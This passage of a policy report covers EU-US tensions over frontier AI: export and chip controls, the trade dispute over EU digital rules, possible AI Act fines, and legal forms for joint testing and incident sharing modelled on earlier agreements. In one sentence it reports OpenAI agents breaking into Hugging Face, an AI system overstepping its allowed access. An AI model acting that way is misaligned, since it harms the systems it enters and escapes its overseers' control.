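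**European capacity** is the only remedy that doesn't depend on American goodwill, but also the slowest and most expensive. At a summit in Paris in early December 2026, eight large European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, formed a coalition to reduce dependence on the United States and China. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, plan to build computing capacity in Europe for training AI models. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) puts the total for the 30 or so projects presented at the summit at just over 3 billion euros, and some of them concern aircraft and cars. By comparison, investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May, although that figure measures the company's worth rather than its spending.

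This money will not buy Europe a rival to Mythos soon, but it could pay for a good model on European servers that keeps hospitals and banks working if they lose access to an American one. Such a model would be less useful for cyber defence, where defenders may face attackers whose models are a year newer. Von der Leyen asked in Paris for investment where the risks of dependence are greatest, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. That seems the right priority. Her tone had also changed since Evian, as she now named the United States alongside China as a country that had restricted access to advanced technology.

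### Chips, and the accord of November 2026

American chip controls affect Europe as a buyer and as a seller. On 15 November the Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. European data centre operators with such chips will presumably have to find out who controls their customers. Unlike the June directive, this was a general rule that companies can read, which shows that the department can regulate this way when it chooses.

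Congress may also limit what Europe can sell. The MATCH Act, which legislators are adding to the annual defence bill, would restrict ASML's sales and servicing of some machines in China. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it. ASML's most advanced machines go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, so the American chip industry depends on Europe too. The EU could threaten to withhold these machines, but it would then be doing what it criticised in June.

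Also on 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, an accord on AI supply networks. The State Department lists the partners as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying an early Financial Times report, put the number of partners at eight.

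The signatories agree to work together to protect sensitive technology, including the goods, software and knowledge that AI supply chains need, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The State Department has proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. The declaration, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not set safety rules for models.

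Neither the EU nor any of its member states was among the ten signatories. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign a week later. On 3 December, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) still reported ten signatories.

The EU belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led initiative behind the declaration. A Commission spokesman confirmed this on 25 June, according to *Евросоюз присоединился к проекту Pax Silica, заявили в Еврокомиссии* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The June directive was still in force that day, so the EU joined an American partnership on AI supply chains while Washington was blocking Europeans' access to two American models.

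Membership in Pax Silica would not have helped them. Japan and South Korea were founding signatories in December 2025, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the June directive covered their citizens too. Before signing the new declaration, the Commission should ask for the working group on security and resilience to draft a procedure for giving notice of restrictions on models. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom would have good reason to support this request.

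## Keeping AI safety apart from the trade dispute over EU digital rules

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later the European Commission fined Google 890 million euros over its search engine and app store, and on 24 July President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs. American and European officials had good reason to talk about runaway agents in the same week that their governments were arguing about EU digital rules. The two issues could easily coincide again, because the trade dispute involves many of the same companies and institutions as the work on AI safety.

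### How the dispute reaches AI

The dispute is mainly about two EU laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. Neither law is about severe risks from AI models. But Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are subject to them and also develop AI models, and Elon Musk controls both the platform X and the AI developer xAI. The AI Office belongs to the same Commission department that enforces the DSA, and Virkkunen publicly defends all of these laws.

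The DMA also regulates some AI products directly. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open parts of Android, its phone operating system, to competing AI assistants, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The order covers voice activation and permission to take actions in other apps. A second order requires Google to share search data with AI services that search the web. Google has challenged both orders in court. These are competition measures, but an outside assistant that can operate a user's other apps is also a security risk, so the Commission can't completely separate competition from security.

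If the Commission fined a developer under the AI Act, the US government could respond with the tools it already uses in the platform dispute: tariffs, visa bans and investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and then retaliate. The retaliation often falls on a different industry, so a French winemaker could lose American customers because of a fine on an AI developer in San Francisco. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), expects the retaliation to hurt European exporters with no direct connection to technology.

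### From the draft Code to the Google fine

The pressure began early in Trump's second term. In February 2025 he promised a review of EU and British laws that he said foster censorship, and two EU commissioners insisted that Europe would keep enforcing its rules (Fortune, 2025). In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the Code of Practice as drafted. This was the administration's most direct intervention against the EU's AI rules, but the Commission still published the Code that July.

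Also in April 2025, the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million under the DMA. The fines came during a 90-day pause in US tariffs. EU officials said the timing was not a political calculation, according to Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech* (2025), but the companies disagreed.

The two sides reached a truce in July 2025 at Turnberry, Trump's golf course in Scotland, and set out the terms in a joint statement that August. According to Frankl (2026), in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*, the central term is a 15% ceiling on tariffs on EU goods. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The statement commits both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but it doesn't name the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act. American negotiators could read this clause as a promise to soften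 EU laws, while the Commission could tell Europeans that it had conceded nothing on them.

About two weeks after the statement, the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion in an antitrust case, and Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation (Fortnam, 2025). In December the Commission fined X about $140 million under the DSA (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, then warned that the US would begin using "every tool at its disposal". The European companies he named as possible targets included SAP, Siemens, Spotify and Mistral AI (Fortune, 2025). Mistral is one of Europe's leading AI developers, so the US government's threat extended beyond the platforms in dispute to advanced AI.

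On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States and accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Thierry Breton, who had been responsible for both the DSA and the AI Act as a European commissioner. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The German Marshall Fund counts travel restrictions among the measures that have made technology central to transatlantic tensions.

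The visa bans went beyond pressure by punishing people for promoting or enforcing European rules. The US therefore failed the test of not punishing enforcement, at least on online speech. It hasn't yet faced that test on frontier AI, but an AI Office official who signs a decision against an American developer now has to consider that it may affect their own ability to travel to the US.

Two days before the European Commission's latest fine against Google, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that some American lawmakers had requested a Section 301 case. The Commission fined Google 460 million euros for favouring its own services in search results and 430 million for stopping app developers from directing users to cheaper offers elsewhere. Trump wrote that the EU was "robbing" American companies and would "pay a very big price". He also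 said the fines would be reversed and promised to open an investigation immediately, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*.

### Where the tariff cases stand

Trump does not seem to have followed through quickly. iPress' *Трамп знову посилює торговельні погрози. Цього разу Європа не ведеться*, which relays a Politico report from August, says that Greer's office had not formally opened the digital investigation but planned to do so soon. On 6 November, Echikson and Bologa still said only that the president had spoken about launching it.

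Two other Section 301 cases already affect the EU. The administration turned to Section 301 after the Supreme Court struck down its earlier emergency tariffs in February 2026. In July it imposed a 10% tariff on EU goods after an investigation into whether trading partners ban imports made with forced labour. On 25 November Greer's office found that the EU and 13 other economies had created too much manufacturing capacity. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, or 20% if consultations or existing commitments prove unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) explains that the 15% would include ordinary customs duties and existing Section 301 tariffs. The proposed tariff isn't in force yet. Comments are due by 5 January 2027, and a hearing begins on 25 January.

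Neither case is about digital rules, but an American negotiator could still ask for the 20% rate by arguing that the EU had broken the August 2025 statement's commitment on digital trade barriers. The administration might then raise tariffs over a technology fine without opening a case about digital rules.

Section 301 at least gives the EU more warning than the emergency tariffs did. Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026) explains that the forced-labour and manufacturing cases both began in March. The first led to a tariff in about four months, and the second will take more than ten. A new case about an AI Act fine would probably also take months, giving officials time to settle the dispute. However, Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* notes that Trump could revive a dormant first-term investigation into European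 digital services taxes, which might be faster.

### Has the pressure worked?

Trump has not stopped the Commission from fining American companies or from starting to enforce the AI Act's rules for model developers on schedule in August 2026. But his threats may have changed how the Commission enforces EU digital rules.

Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that tariff threats have influenced the Commission's approach to cases against American companies for 18 months and divided its officials over how firmly to enforce new rules. One official said that officials weren't stupid and avoided needless provocation. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure keeps it from opening investigations. Both accounts could be true, since the Commission can open a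 case and still set a low fine or announce it during a quiet week.

Some Europeans think the latest Google fine was too low. The German Green MEP Alexandra Geese compares it to a fine for fare dodging that costs less than the ticket (Keating, *EU issues rash of competition fines against US tech giants*). Critics also complained that the Commission had still not published a decision on how Google uses journalists' work in its AI summaries.

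There is too little evidence to say whether the threats have weakened enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission has not fined a developer under the Act, but it has only had the power to do so since August, and it makes sense for an office with a small technical staff to start with dialogue. A clearer sign would be a case in which the AI Office's experts recommended action and the Commission's leaders delayed it because of trade talks, though outsiders might only learn of this from a leak.

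### What the Omnibus changed

Americans who think pressure works can point to the EU's 2026 Omnibus, which relaxed parts of its digital laws. It postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The rules will apply to most of these systems from December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

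Washington was probably not the main cause of the delay to the high-risk rules. The duties on general-purpose models fall mostly on American developers, so an EU that wanted to please Trump would have delayed those first. The high-risk rules also burden European banks, hospitals and manufacturers.

Europeans had their own reasons for wanting a delay. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness described regulation as an obstacle to European AI before Trump won his second term. In July 2025 the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those duties began the next month. Technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, so companies could not be sure how to comply. When the German Marshall Fund visited Brussels in December 2025, it found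 that many EU officials supported simplification, though civil society groups saw simplification as a complete reversal that weakened people's rights.

American pressure may still have made the delay easier to pass. But the EU kept the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI, despite requests from both Washington and its own companies. That is a good reason to expect the EU to keep enforcing that part.

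### The American case against the EU's rules

The strongest American complaint is that the AI Act is vague. It doesn't specify exactly how much systemic risk is acceptable, and its definition of a serious incident is unclear enough that experts disagree about the Hugging Face case. A developer that guesses wrong could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, much of it earned outside Europe. Large companies can pay lawyers to reduce that risk, but they may also release a product late in Europe or not at all.

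EU digital rules can have visible **drawbacks for users**. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said that to comply with the DMA the company had to remove live hotel and flight prices from its search results and dismantle safety protections in its app store. Gay Pages SA's *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026), a reprint of a Euronews article, quotes him. Forbes, in *Europe’s attacks on US tech firms must stop*, complains of delayed launches, missing features and about $5 billion in privacy penalties on American companies.

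Critics also say that **the burden falls mainly on American companies**. Greer said that EU fines on Google alone exceed 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute. ICLE's *From Google Fines to French Wine*, by an American law and economics centre, says that after two years of DMA enforcement, the view that Europe is taxing American companies is much harder to dismiss. Greer also calls recent DMA measures "de facto forced technology transfer". That complaint is about competition law, but an American security official could make a similar one about the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand a model's weights. Thieves who stole the weights from a European server could use the model without its safeguards.

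### The European reply

EU officials answer that American authorities often object to the same conduct. The Commission points out that US antitrust authorities are also investigating how Google treats app developers. Boursorama's *Régulation de la tech* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told AFP the differences were "not so great". She said that Europe regulates in advance, while Americans often sue afterwards. In late August, for example, Meta settled with almost all US states, agreeing to night-time curfews and time limits for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook. Virkkunen also contrasted the hundreds of American state rules on AI with the single EU law for the whole market.

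The EU also investigates companies that aren't American. The Commission has sent the Chinese-founded platform TikTok preliminary findings on addictive design that resemble those it sent Meta. In AI, Mistral has to follow the same rules as OpenAI if its model is powerful enough. Companies can challenge fines in court, though this can be slow. EU judges recently upheld a fine of more than $4 billion on Google after almost eight years, according to DW.

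The German Marshall Fund doubts that the AI Act explains much of Europe's lag in AI, because many of the Act's provisions had not yet taken effect. The Fund blames more immediate problems, including fragmented capital markets, energy costs, and a shortage of talent and computing power.

The European reply to the complaint that the AI rules discriminate against American companies is convincing. The Act applies to a model because of what it can do or how much computation went into it, and most of the affected developers are American because Americans build most of the leading models. The reply to the complaint that the rules are vague is weaker. Besides examples of reportable incidents, the Commission could publish examples of risks it considers unacceptable. This would not require a change in the law or a trade concession.

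### What a fine under the AI Act might look like

An EU official said Google's fine equalled 0.22% of its annual global revenue, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*. That implies revenue of about 405 billion euros, which the table uses to compare the fine with the maximum Google could pay under each law.

| | Share of revenue | Amount |
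|---|---|---|
| Google's DMA fine, July 2026 | 0.22% | €890 million |
| Maximum AI Act fine for a provider of a general-purpose model | 3% | About €12 billion |
| Maximum DMA fine for a first breach | 10% | About €40 billion |

The AI Act maximum is almost 14 times the fine that made Trump threaten tariffs. However, the Commission rarely imposes fines close to the maximum. It fined Google in two separate decisions, and the larger fine, 460 million euros, was just over 1% of the DMA maximum. The same fraction of the AI Act maximum would be about 140 million euros. A company that earns money only from AI would also face a lower maximum than Google. With annual revenue of 20 billion euros, for example, it could be fined at most 600 million.

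Tariffs could cost far more than this. Raising the US rate from 15% to 20% would add 5 billion euros a year in duties for every 100 billion euros of European goods imported annually, if trade stayed the same. American importers would pay these duties, but European exporters would have to cut prices or lose sales. If the Commission thought only about money, it would hardly ever fine an American developer.

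Fixing a dangerous model, though, is more useful than fining its developer. In its first AI Act cases, the Commission should seek binding commitments to fix the problem, and fine any company that refuses to make them or breaks them. Trump would find it harder to describe such a case as robbery. Geese's objection to cheap fines would still apply if companies learned to wait until they were caught and then promise to do better, so the Commission should also fine any developer that deliberately hides a danger.

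### Ways to contain the conflict

The two governments could discuss AI safety and trade separately. The AI Office would talk to CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Force about tests and incidents, while the Commission's trade officials talked to Greer about tariffs and platforms. Neither side would offer to weaken AI enforcement in exchange for a lower tariff, or stop sharing warnings because of a fine. But Greer said after the Google fine that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". He was talking about the DMA, and the EU should ask the White House to confirm that his condition doesn't apply to urgent warnings about AI.

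The EU would also have to keep AI safety separate from the trade dispute. Nelson recounts that in 2025 von der Leyen warned that the EU might tax large American technology companies if trade talks failed. Whatever the Commission decides about taxes, it should say publicly that it will never use the AI Act to retaliate for a tariff. Otherwise, American officials would have good reason to suspect the motive behind every safety case.

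When the Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings, it could also send the US government a short summary on the same day, without trade secrets, and invite technical corrections. Although the White House could use the three weeks or more before a fine to threaten tariffs, the developer would probably tell the government about the case anyway. An early summary would at least let American scientists see the Commission's evidence before the president had taken a position.

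The Commission could also choose its first cases with security in mind. If it acted against a developer that lacked the internal controls described in the White House Accord, it would be enforcing something Trump himself had asked for. It should handle copyright complaints in separate decisions, since payment for training data looks much more like a trade issue. One risk of the security argument is that Washington may reply that American security is for Americans to judge, as it did in effect with the June directive on Anthropic's models.

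Finally, independent experts could do more of the work that leads to a decision. When the Commission appoints outsiders to evaluate a model, it could publish their technical findings, leaving out dangerous details, before it decides on a fine. Testers from countries outside the dispute, such as Canada or Japan, could repeat the most important tests. The German Marshall Fund suggests that the AI Office consider dropping its requirement that employees be EU nationals, which would let it hire American specialists.

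Experts can't take the political decision away from the Commission, and good evidence may not change Trump's mind. He claimed that the EU had fined Google "without explanation", although the Commission had published its reasons the day before. But American courts, committee chairs in Congress and rival developers could also read the experts' findings, and Trump would need some of them on his side to keep a tariff in place for long.

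## Choosing a legal form, with lessons from earlier EU-US agreements

Joint tests, an incident exchange and notice of export restrictions would each need a written agreement between the EU and the US, which could be anything from a pair of letters to a treaty. More binding forms are usually harder to leave, but more people have to approve them. The times below are rough estimates, based partly on how long earlier agreements took.

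| Form | Who must consent in the US | Who must consent in the EU | Time | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of letters between agencies | The agency, in practice with White House approval | The AI Office for purely technical matters, otherwise the Council | Weeks | Either office stops |
| Non-binding arrangement | The executive branch | The Council, before talks and before signature | Months | Either side stops |
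| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | The Council, and Parliament if it covers the AI Act's subject matter | 1 to 3 years | A later president withdraws |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Both chambers and the president | Same | 2 to 4 years | A president may withdraw, but only Congress can repeal the law behind it |
| Treaty | Two thirds of the Senate and the president | Same | Several years | Presidents have withdrawn without a Senate vote |

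### What Washington can sign

American lawyers normally use "treaty" only for an agreement that two thirds of the Senate has approved. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that any other binding agreement is an executive agreement. It cites estimates that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements. The United States could therefore make a binding agreement on AI without two-thirds approval in the Senate.

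The president must base an executive agreement on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or his own constitutional powers. No statute or treaty deals with frontier AI, so an agreement on it would mostly have to rest on his own powers. If it isn't clear whether those powers cover the subject, courts are more likely to uphold the agreement when Congress has approved of it or stayed silent. Even if courts upheld the agreement, it probably wouldn't let a CAISI scientist send the EU a trade secret that federal law protects.

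Congress could fix this by approving an agreement, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement. It can also authorise agreements in advance, as the CLOUD Act of 2018 did for data-sharing with certain foreign governments. A similar law could set conditions for sharing AI incident reports and leave the administration to negotiate with the EU.

A treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes in the new Senate, and it might not last any longer. President Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020, both without a Senate vote. Congress can also override a treaty inside the United States by passing a later law, although this breaks the country's international obligations, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. The best protection for a commitment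 is a statute that requires American officials to carry it out.

Non-binding texts are much easier, but even a short exchange of letters should state that it creates no legal obligations, because under State Department rules an agreement generally counts as binding unless it says otherwise. A law in effect since September 2023 requires the executive branch to publish important non-binding texts and report them to Congress, but it exempts those based on military or intelligence powers. If Clayton signed an arrangement as Director of National Intelligence, Congress might therefore never see it. The Commerce Department would be a better signatory, because committee chairs could then ask whether the department was keeping its promises.

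### What Brussels can sign

For a binding agreement, the EU follows Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). The Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, authorises them. The Council later authorises the signature and concludes the agreement. It normally votes by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

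The European Parliament must also consent if the agreement covers a field in which it normally legislates with the Council. Parliament and the Council passed the AI Act together, so Parliament would have a veto over a binding agreement on the same duties. Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to check a planned agreement against the EU treaties, and a negative opinion blocks the agreement until its text or the treaties change.

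Article 218 allows the Council to let the EU's negotiator approve later changes to an agreement through a simplified procedure, which would suit AI. The main agreement could require the two sides to share test results, and an annex could list the tests. Officials could then update the annex as models changed.

The EU has to complete this procedure whether Congress has approved the agreement or the president has acted alone. **An executive agreement on the president's own authority is therefore a worse choice for the EU than one backed by Congress.** It would take the EU as much work, and the next president could leave it far more easily.

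The Commission has sometimes tried to avoid the procedure. In 1994 the Court ruled that the Commission had no power to conclude a binding antitrust agreement with the United States on its own. It was more careful with guidelines on regulatory cooperation, which its officials negotiated with the Americans from July 1999 to February 2002. Nobody signed the final text, under which regulators "intend to apply" the guidelines "on a voluntary basis". France sued anyway, arguing that such a detailed text was binding in substance.

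The Court of Justice of the European Communities ruled against France in *France v Commission* (Case C-233/02, 2004). It held that a text is binding only if the parties intended to be bound, and these parties plainly had not. But it warned that the Commission must respect the division of powers between the EU's institutions even when it adopts a non-binding text. Here the Council had approved the plan behind the guidelines, and the Commission had kept a committee of member states informed.

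The Court of Justice of the European Union was stricter in *Council v Commission* (2016), where it annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding text on Swiss payments to Croatia without asking the Council. In *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council's lawyers conclude that the Council must explicitly approve such a text twice, before talks open and again before signature. They apply this even to a text that repeats existing EU policy or carries the name of a single Commission department. The Council had won the case, so its lawyers had an interest in reading the judgment broadly.

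On that reading, the AI Office could not sign an incident-sharing arrangement with CAISI on its own. It could probably exchange letters about the settings for a joint test, since comparing test methods is technical work rather than foreign policy. The exact line between the two is unsettled, so the Commission should ask the Council early. The Commission already followed the EU's procedure for non-binding texts for the Trade and Technology Council's roadmap on AI.

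### Mutual recognition and equivalence

A legal text can let each side rely on the other's work as well as share information. Under **mutual recognition**, each side accepts the other's inspections, tests or certificates in place of its own. For example, after a French inspector visits a medicine factory in Lyon, the American regulator can use the report instead of sending its own inspector. Each side can still have its own rules and refuse a product it considers dangerous.

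In an **equivalence** decision, one side finds that the other's rules achieve the same result as its own, and then treats companies that follow those rules as compliant. Two governments may coordinate their decisions, but each can withdraw its own.

Under mutual recognition, the AI Office might accept CAISI's test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under equivalence, it might treat compliance with a future US law as meeting a developer's duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. The Act lets foreign bodies assess high-risk AI systems if the EU has an agreement with their country, but it has no such clause for general-purpose models and no general rule on equivalence. The Office could use American results as evidence today, but the EU would probably have to amend the Act before the Office could rely on them entirely.

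### Aircraft and medicines

The EU and the US signed an aviation safety agreement in June 2008, and it took effect in May 2011. The authority where an aircraft is designed does most of the certification work. The other authority then validates the result, concentrating on new features and on differences between the two sets of rules. For some simpler parts, it accepts the first certificate without its own technical review. Airbus and Boeing therefore don't have to repeat the full certification process across the Atlantic.

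The EU-US aviation safety agreement survived a serious mistake by one side because it left the other free to disagree. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and its European counterpart, EASA, had validated that decision. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did, reviewed the redesign itself and let the MAX fly again in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Any agreement on AI models should leave the AI Office equally free to disagree with its US counterpart.

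The drug agreement worked only on the second attempt. In 1998 the two sides agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they never fully put this into practice, according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In 2012 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to recognise foreign inspections if it found that the foreign authority could meet US requirements, according to the FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*. The regulators also ran joint pilot projects, and they revived the agreement in 2017.

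The EU confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections were as good as its own. The FDA then assessed the European authorities country by country. It had approved the authorities of seven of today's 27 member states when the new system started on 1 November 2017, and it approved the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019. Since then, companies importing American medicines into the EU have not had to retest each batch if the manufacturer already tested it in the United States. The two sides added veterinary medicines in May 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the European authorities for these medicines in May 2026.

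Recognition can be partial. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the FDA accepts Malta's inspections for human medicines, except sterile ones. Human vaccines are still not covered. Either side can inspect any factory in exceptional cases, and GMP Compliance's *Despite MRA* notes that either may decline a particular inspection document.

The results are useful but modest. In the 2024 financial year, the FDA counted 972 drug quality inspections and a record 198 under mutual recognition agreements, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA*. The second figure covers all the FDA's partners, including Britain and Switzerland. The European drug industry association EFPIA reports a positive effect and wants the EU-US agreement to cover vaccines too.

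### Insurance and clearing houses

The insurance agreement is the best model for handling the awkward division of power over AI between the US federal government and the states, because states also supervise insurers. European reinsurers, which insure other insurers, used to have to post collateral in the United States to cover what they might owe American clients. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 authorised the Treasury and the US Trade Representative to negotiate agreements on such matters. Congress then has 90 days to examine the text.

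The negotiators finished on 13 January 2017, a week before President Trump's first inauguration. His administration signed the agreement that September, and it entered into force in April 2018. A European reinsurer no longer has to post the collateral if it has at least 226 million euros in capital and meets a set solvency ratio, among other conditions. In return, EU supervisors stopped applying their group-wide rules to American insurers' worldwide business. The states had five years, until September 2022, to change their laws before the federal government could override them, and they met the deadline.

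The Trump administration carried out an agreement that its predecessor had negotiated. A statute supported the agreement, and American insurers stood to gain from it. A similar agreement on AI could bring US state laws closer to the EU's, but if its standards were low, it could displace stronger rules in California or Illinois.

The EU and US needed no joint agreement on clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a derivative (a contract whose value depends on, say, an interest rate) and takes over if one of them fails to pay. To protect itself, it collects a deposit called margin. The EU required enough margin to cover two days of price movements. The US required enough for one day, but its method of calculation could produce larger deposits for clients. The two sides argued for about three years over whether these rules were equally safe.

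On 10 February 2016 the Commission and the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, announced a common approach. In March the Commission declared the American rules equivalent, on conditions that included two days of margin for clearing members' own trades. The CFTC, in turn, let European clearing houses meet some American requirements by following EU rules. In June the EU's markets authority recognised CME, the big Chicago clearing house, which let European banks keep using it without facing much higher capital charges.

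Parallel decisions are quick to adopt once the technical disagreements are resolved, but easy to reopen. When the EU later revised its law on clearing houses, the CFTC's chairman accused it of going back on the 2016 deal and threatened to retaliate. The two regulators eventually settled the dispute, partly because each had legal powers the other needed.

### Three attempts at data transfers

EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the Commission has three times accepted a substitute. Companies promise to follow certain principles, the FTC enforces those promises, and the US government gives assurances about surveillance.

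| Arrangement | Began | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000 | The Court of Justice struck it down in 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | 2016 | The Court of Justice struck it down in 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | 2023 | The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025; an appeal is pending |

Both times it struck down an arrangement, the Court found that American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and legal redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). After the second ruling, companies waited three years for a replacement. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, warned that the third arrangement was still politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

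Such a change came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. When the Commission approved the framework in 2023, it relied partly on the FTC's independence and noted that a president could remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty (Mondaq, *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers*). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has asked the Commission to review the framework.

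Officials on both sides say the Data Privacy Framework is still sound. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes Alex Greenstein of the Commerce Department, who sees no practical effect because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said its assessment was continuing and that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. But Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases brought down the first two arrangements, is preparing another case.

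Companies want the framework to survive. More than 3,700 organisations take part, and in June *Microsoft Joins Fight To Preserve EU-US Data Transfer Pact* (Grande, 2026) reported that Microsoft had obtained permission to support the Commission in court. This demand helps explain why the two sides kept trying, but it couldn't make up for weak legal protection.

US officials have good evidence for doubting that EU commitments last. The United States made promises and the Commission accepted them, but the EU's judges twice cancelled the result. This is another reason to get the Council's authorisation right and, for a binding agreement, to consider asking the Court's opinion before signing.

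The White House Accord looks a lot like these arrangements, since it also combines voluntary promises by companies with possible FTC action against those that lie. The Commission should not declare it equivalent to the AI Act, because a court could easily find that no American authority makes companies keep to the Accord.

### What AI still lacks

The successful agreements relied on laws and regulators with real powers on both sides. For frontier AI, the EU has both and the US federal government has neither. A federal statute would help. After Trump v. Slaughter, however, the EU could not expect the head of a new American regulator to be independent of the president, so it should look for specific duties in the statute, such as a requirement to report incidents within a fixed number of days.

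The successful agreements also relied on requirements that inspectors could check. Regulators can verify that a reinsurer has the required 226 million euros, and drug inspectors follow detailed manufacturing standards. AI models are harder to check because nobody has agreed how much help with a biological weapon makes a model too dangerous, and a developer can update a model the week after a test.

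Commercial demand for mutual recognition is weaker in AI than it was in pharmaceuticals. Drug companies wanted it because two authorities were inspecting the same factories. American AI developers face no compulsory federal test that would duplicate a European one, so a deal would save them little. If Congress required audits, developers would soon have a reason to lobby for an audit that Europe also accepted.

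### A sequence for the next few years

Nelson recommends starting with narrow prohibitions and information sharing, which could grow into closer cooperation. The drug agreement supports a gradual approach, since regulators who had tested each other's work made a success of a promise that had failed in 1998. For AI, each step should depend on something that has happened, not on a date:

| Step | Subject | Form | Event that justifies the next step |
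|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Now | A first joint test and a list of emergency contacts | Letters between agencies | The offices complete an emergency drill, and the Council authorises talks |
| 2 | Incident warnings and notice of export restrictions | Non-binding arrangement | Congress lets agencies share confidential AI reports with the EU |
| 3 | Confidential incident reports and test results | Agreement that Congress has authorised | A US law requires independent tests or audits, an agency can enforce it, and joint results have matched for two years |
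| 4 | One narrow test, such as help with biological weapons | Mutual recognition, with a right to repeat the test | Each side has found the other's results reliable enough to add a second test |

The AI Office can write the first letters this month and state in them that they are not binding. The January drill needs only the contact list and an invented incident, so it doesn't have to wait for the Council. But the Commission should ask now for permission to negotiate the second step, because two rounds of approval could easily take until summer.

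The non-binding arrangement should ask either side to give 90 days' notice before leaving. Nobody could enforce the notice period, but a government that ignored it would have to explain why. If Congress never passes the law needed for the third step, the two sides should improve the second step rather than rely on the president's own authority.

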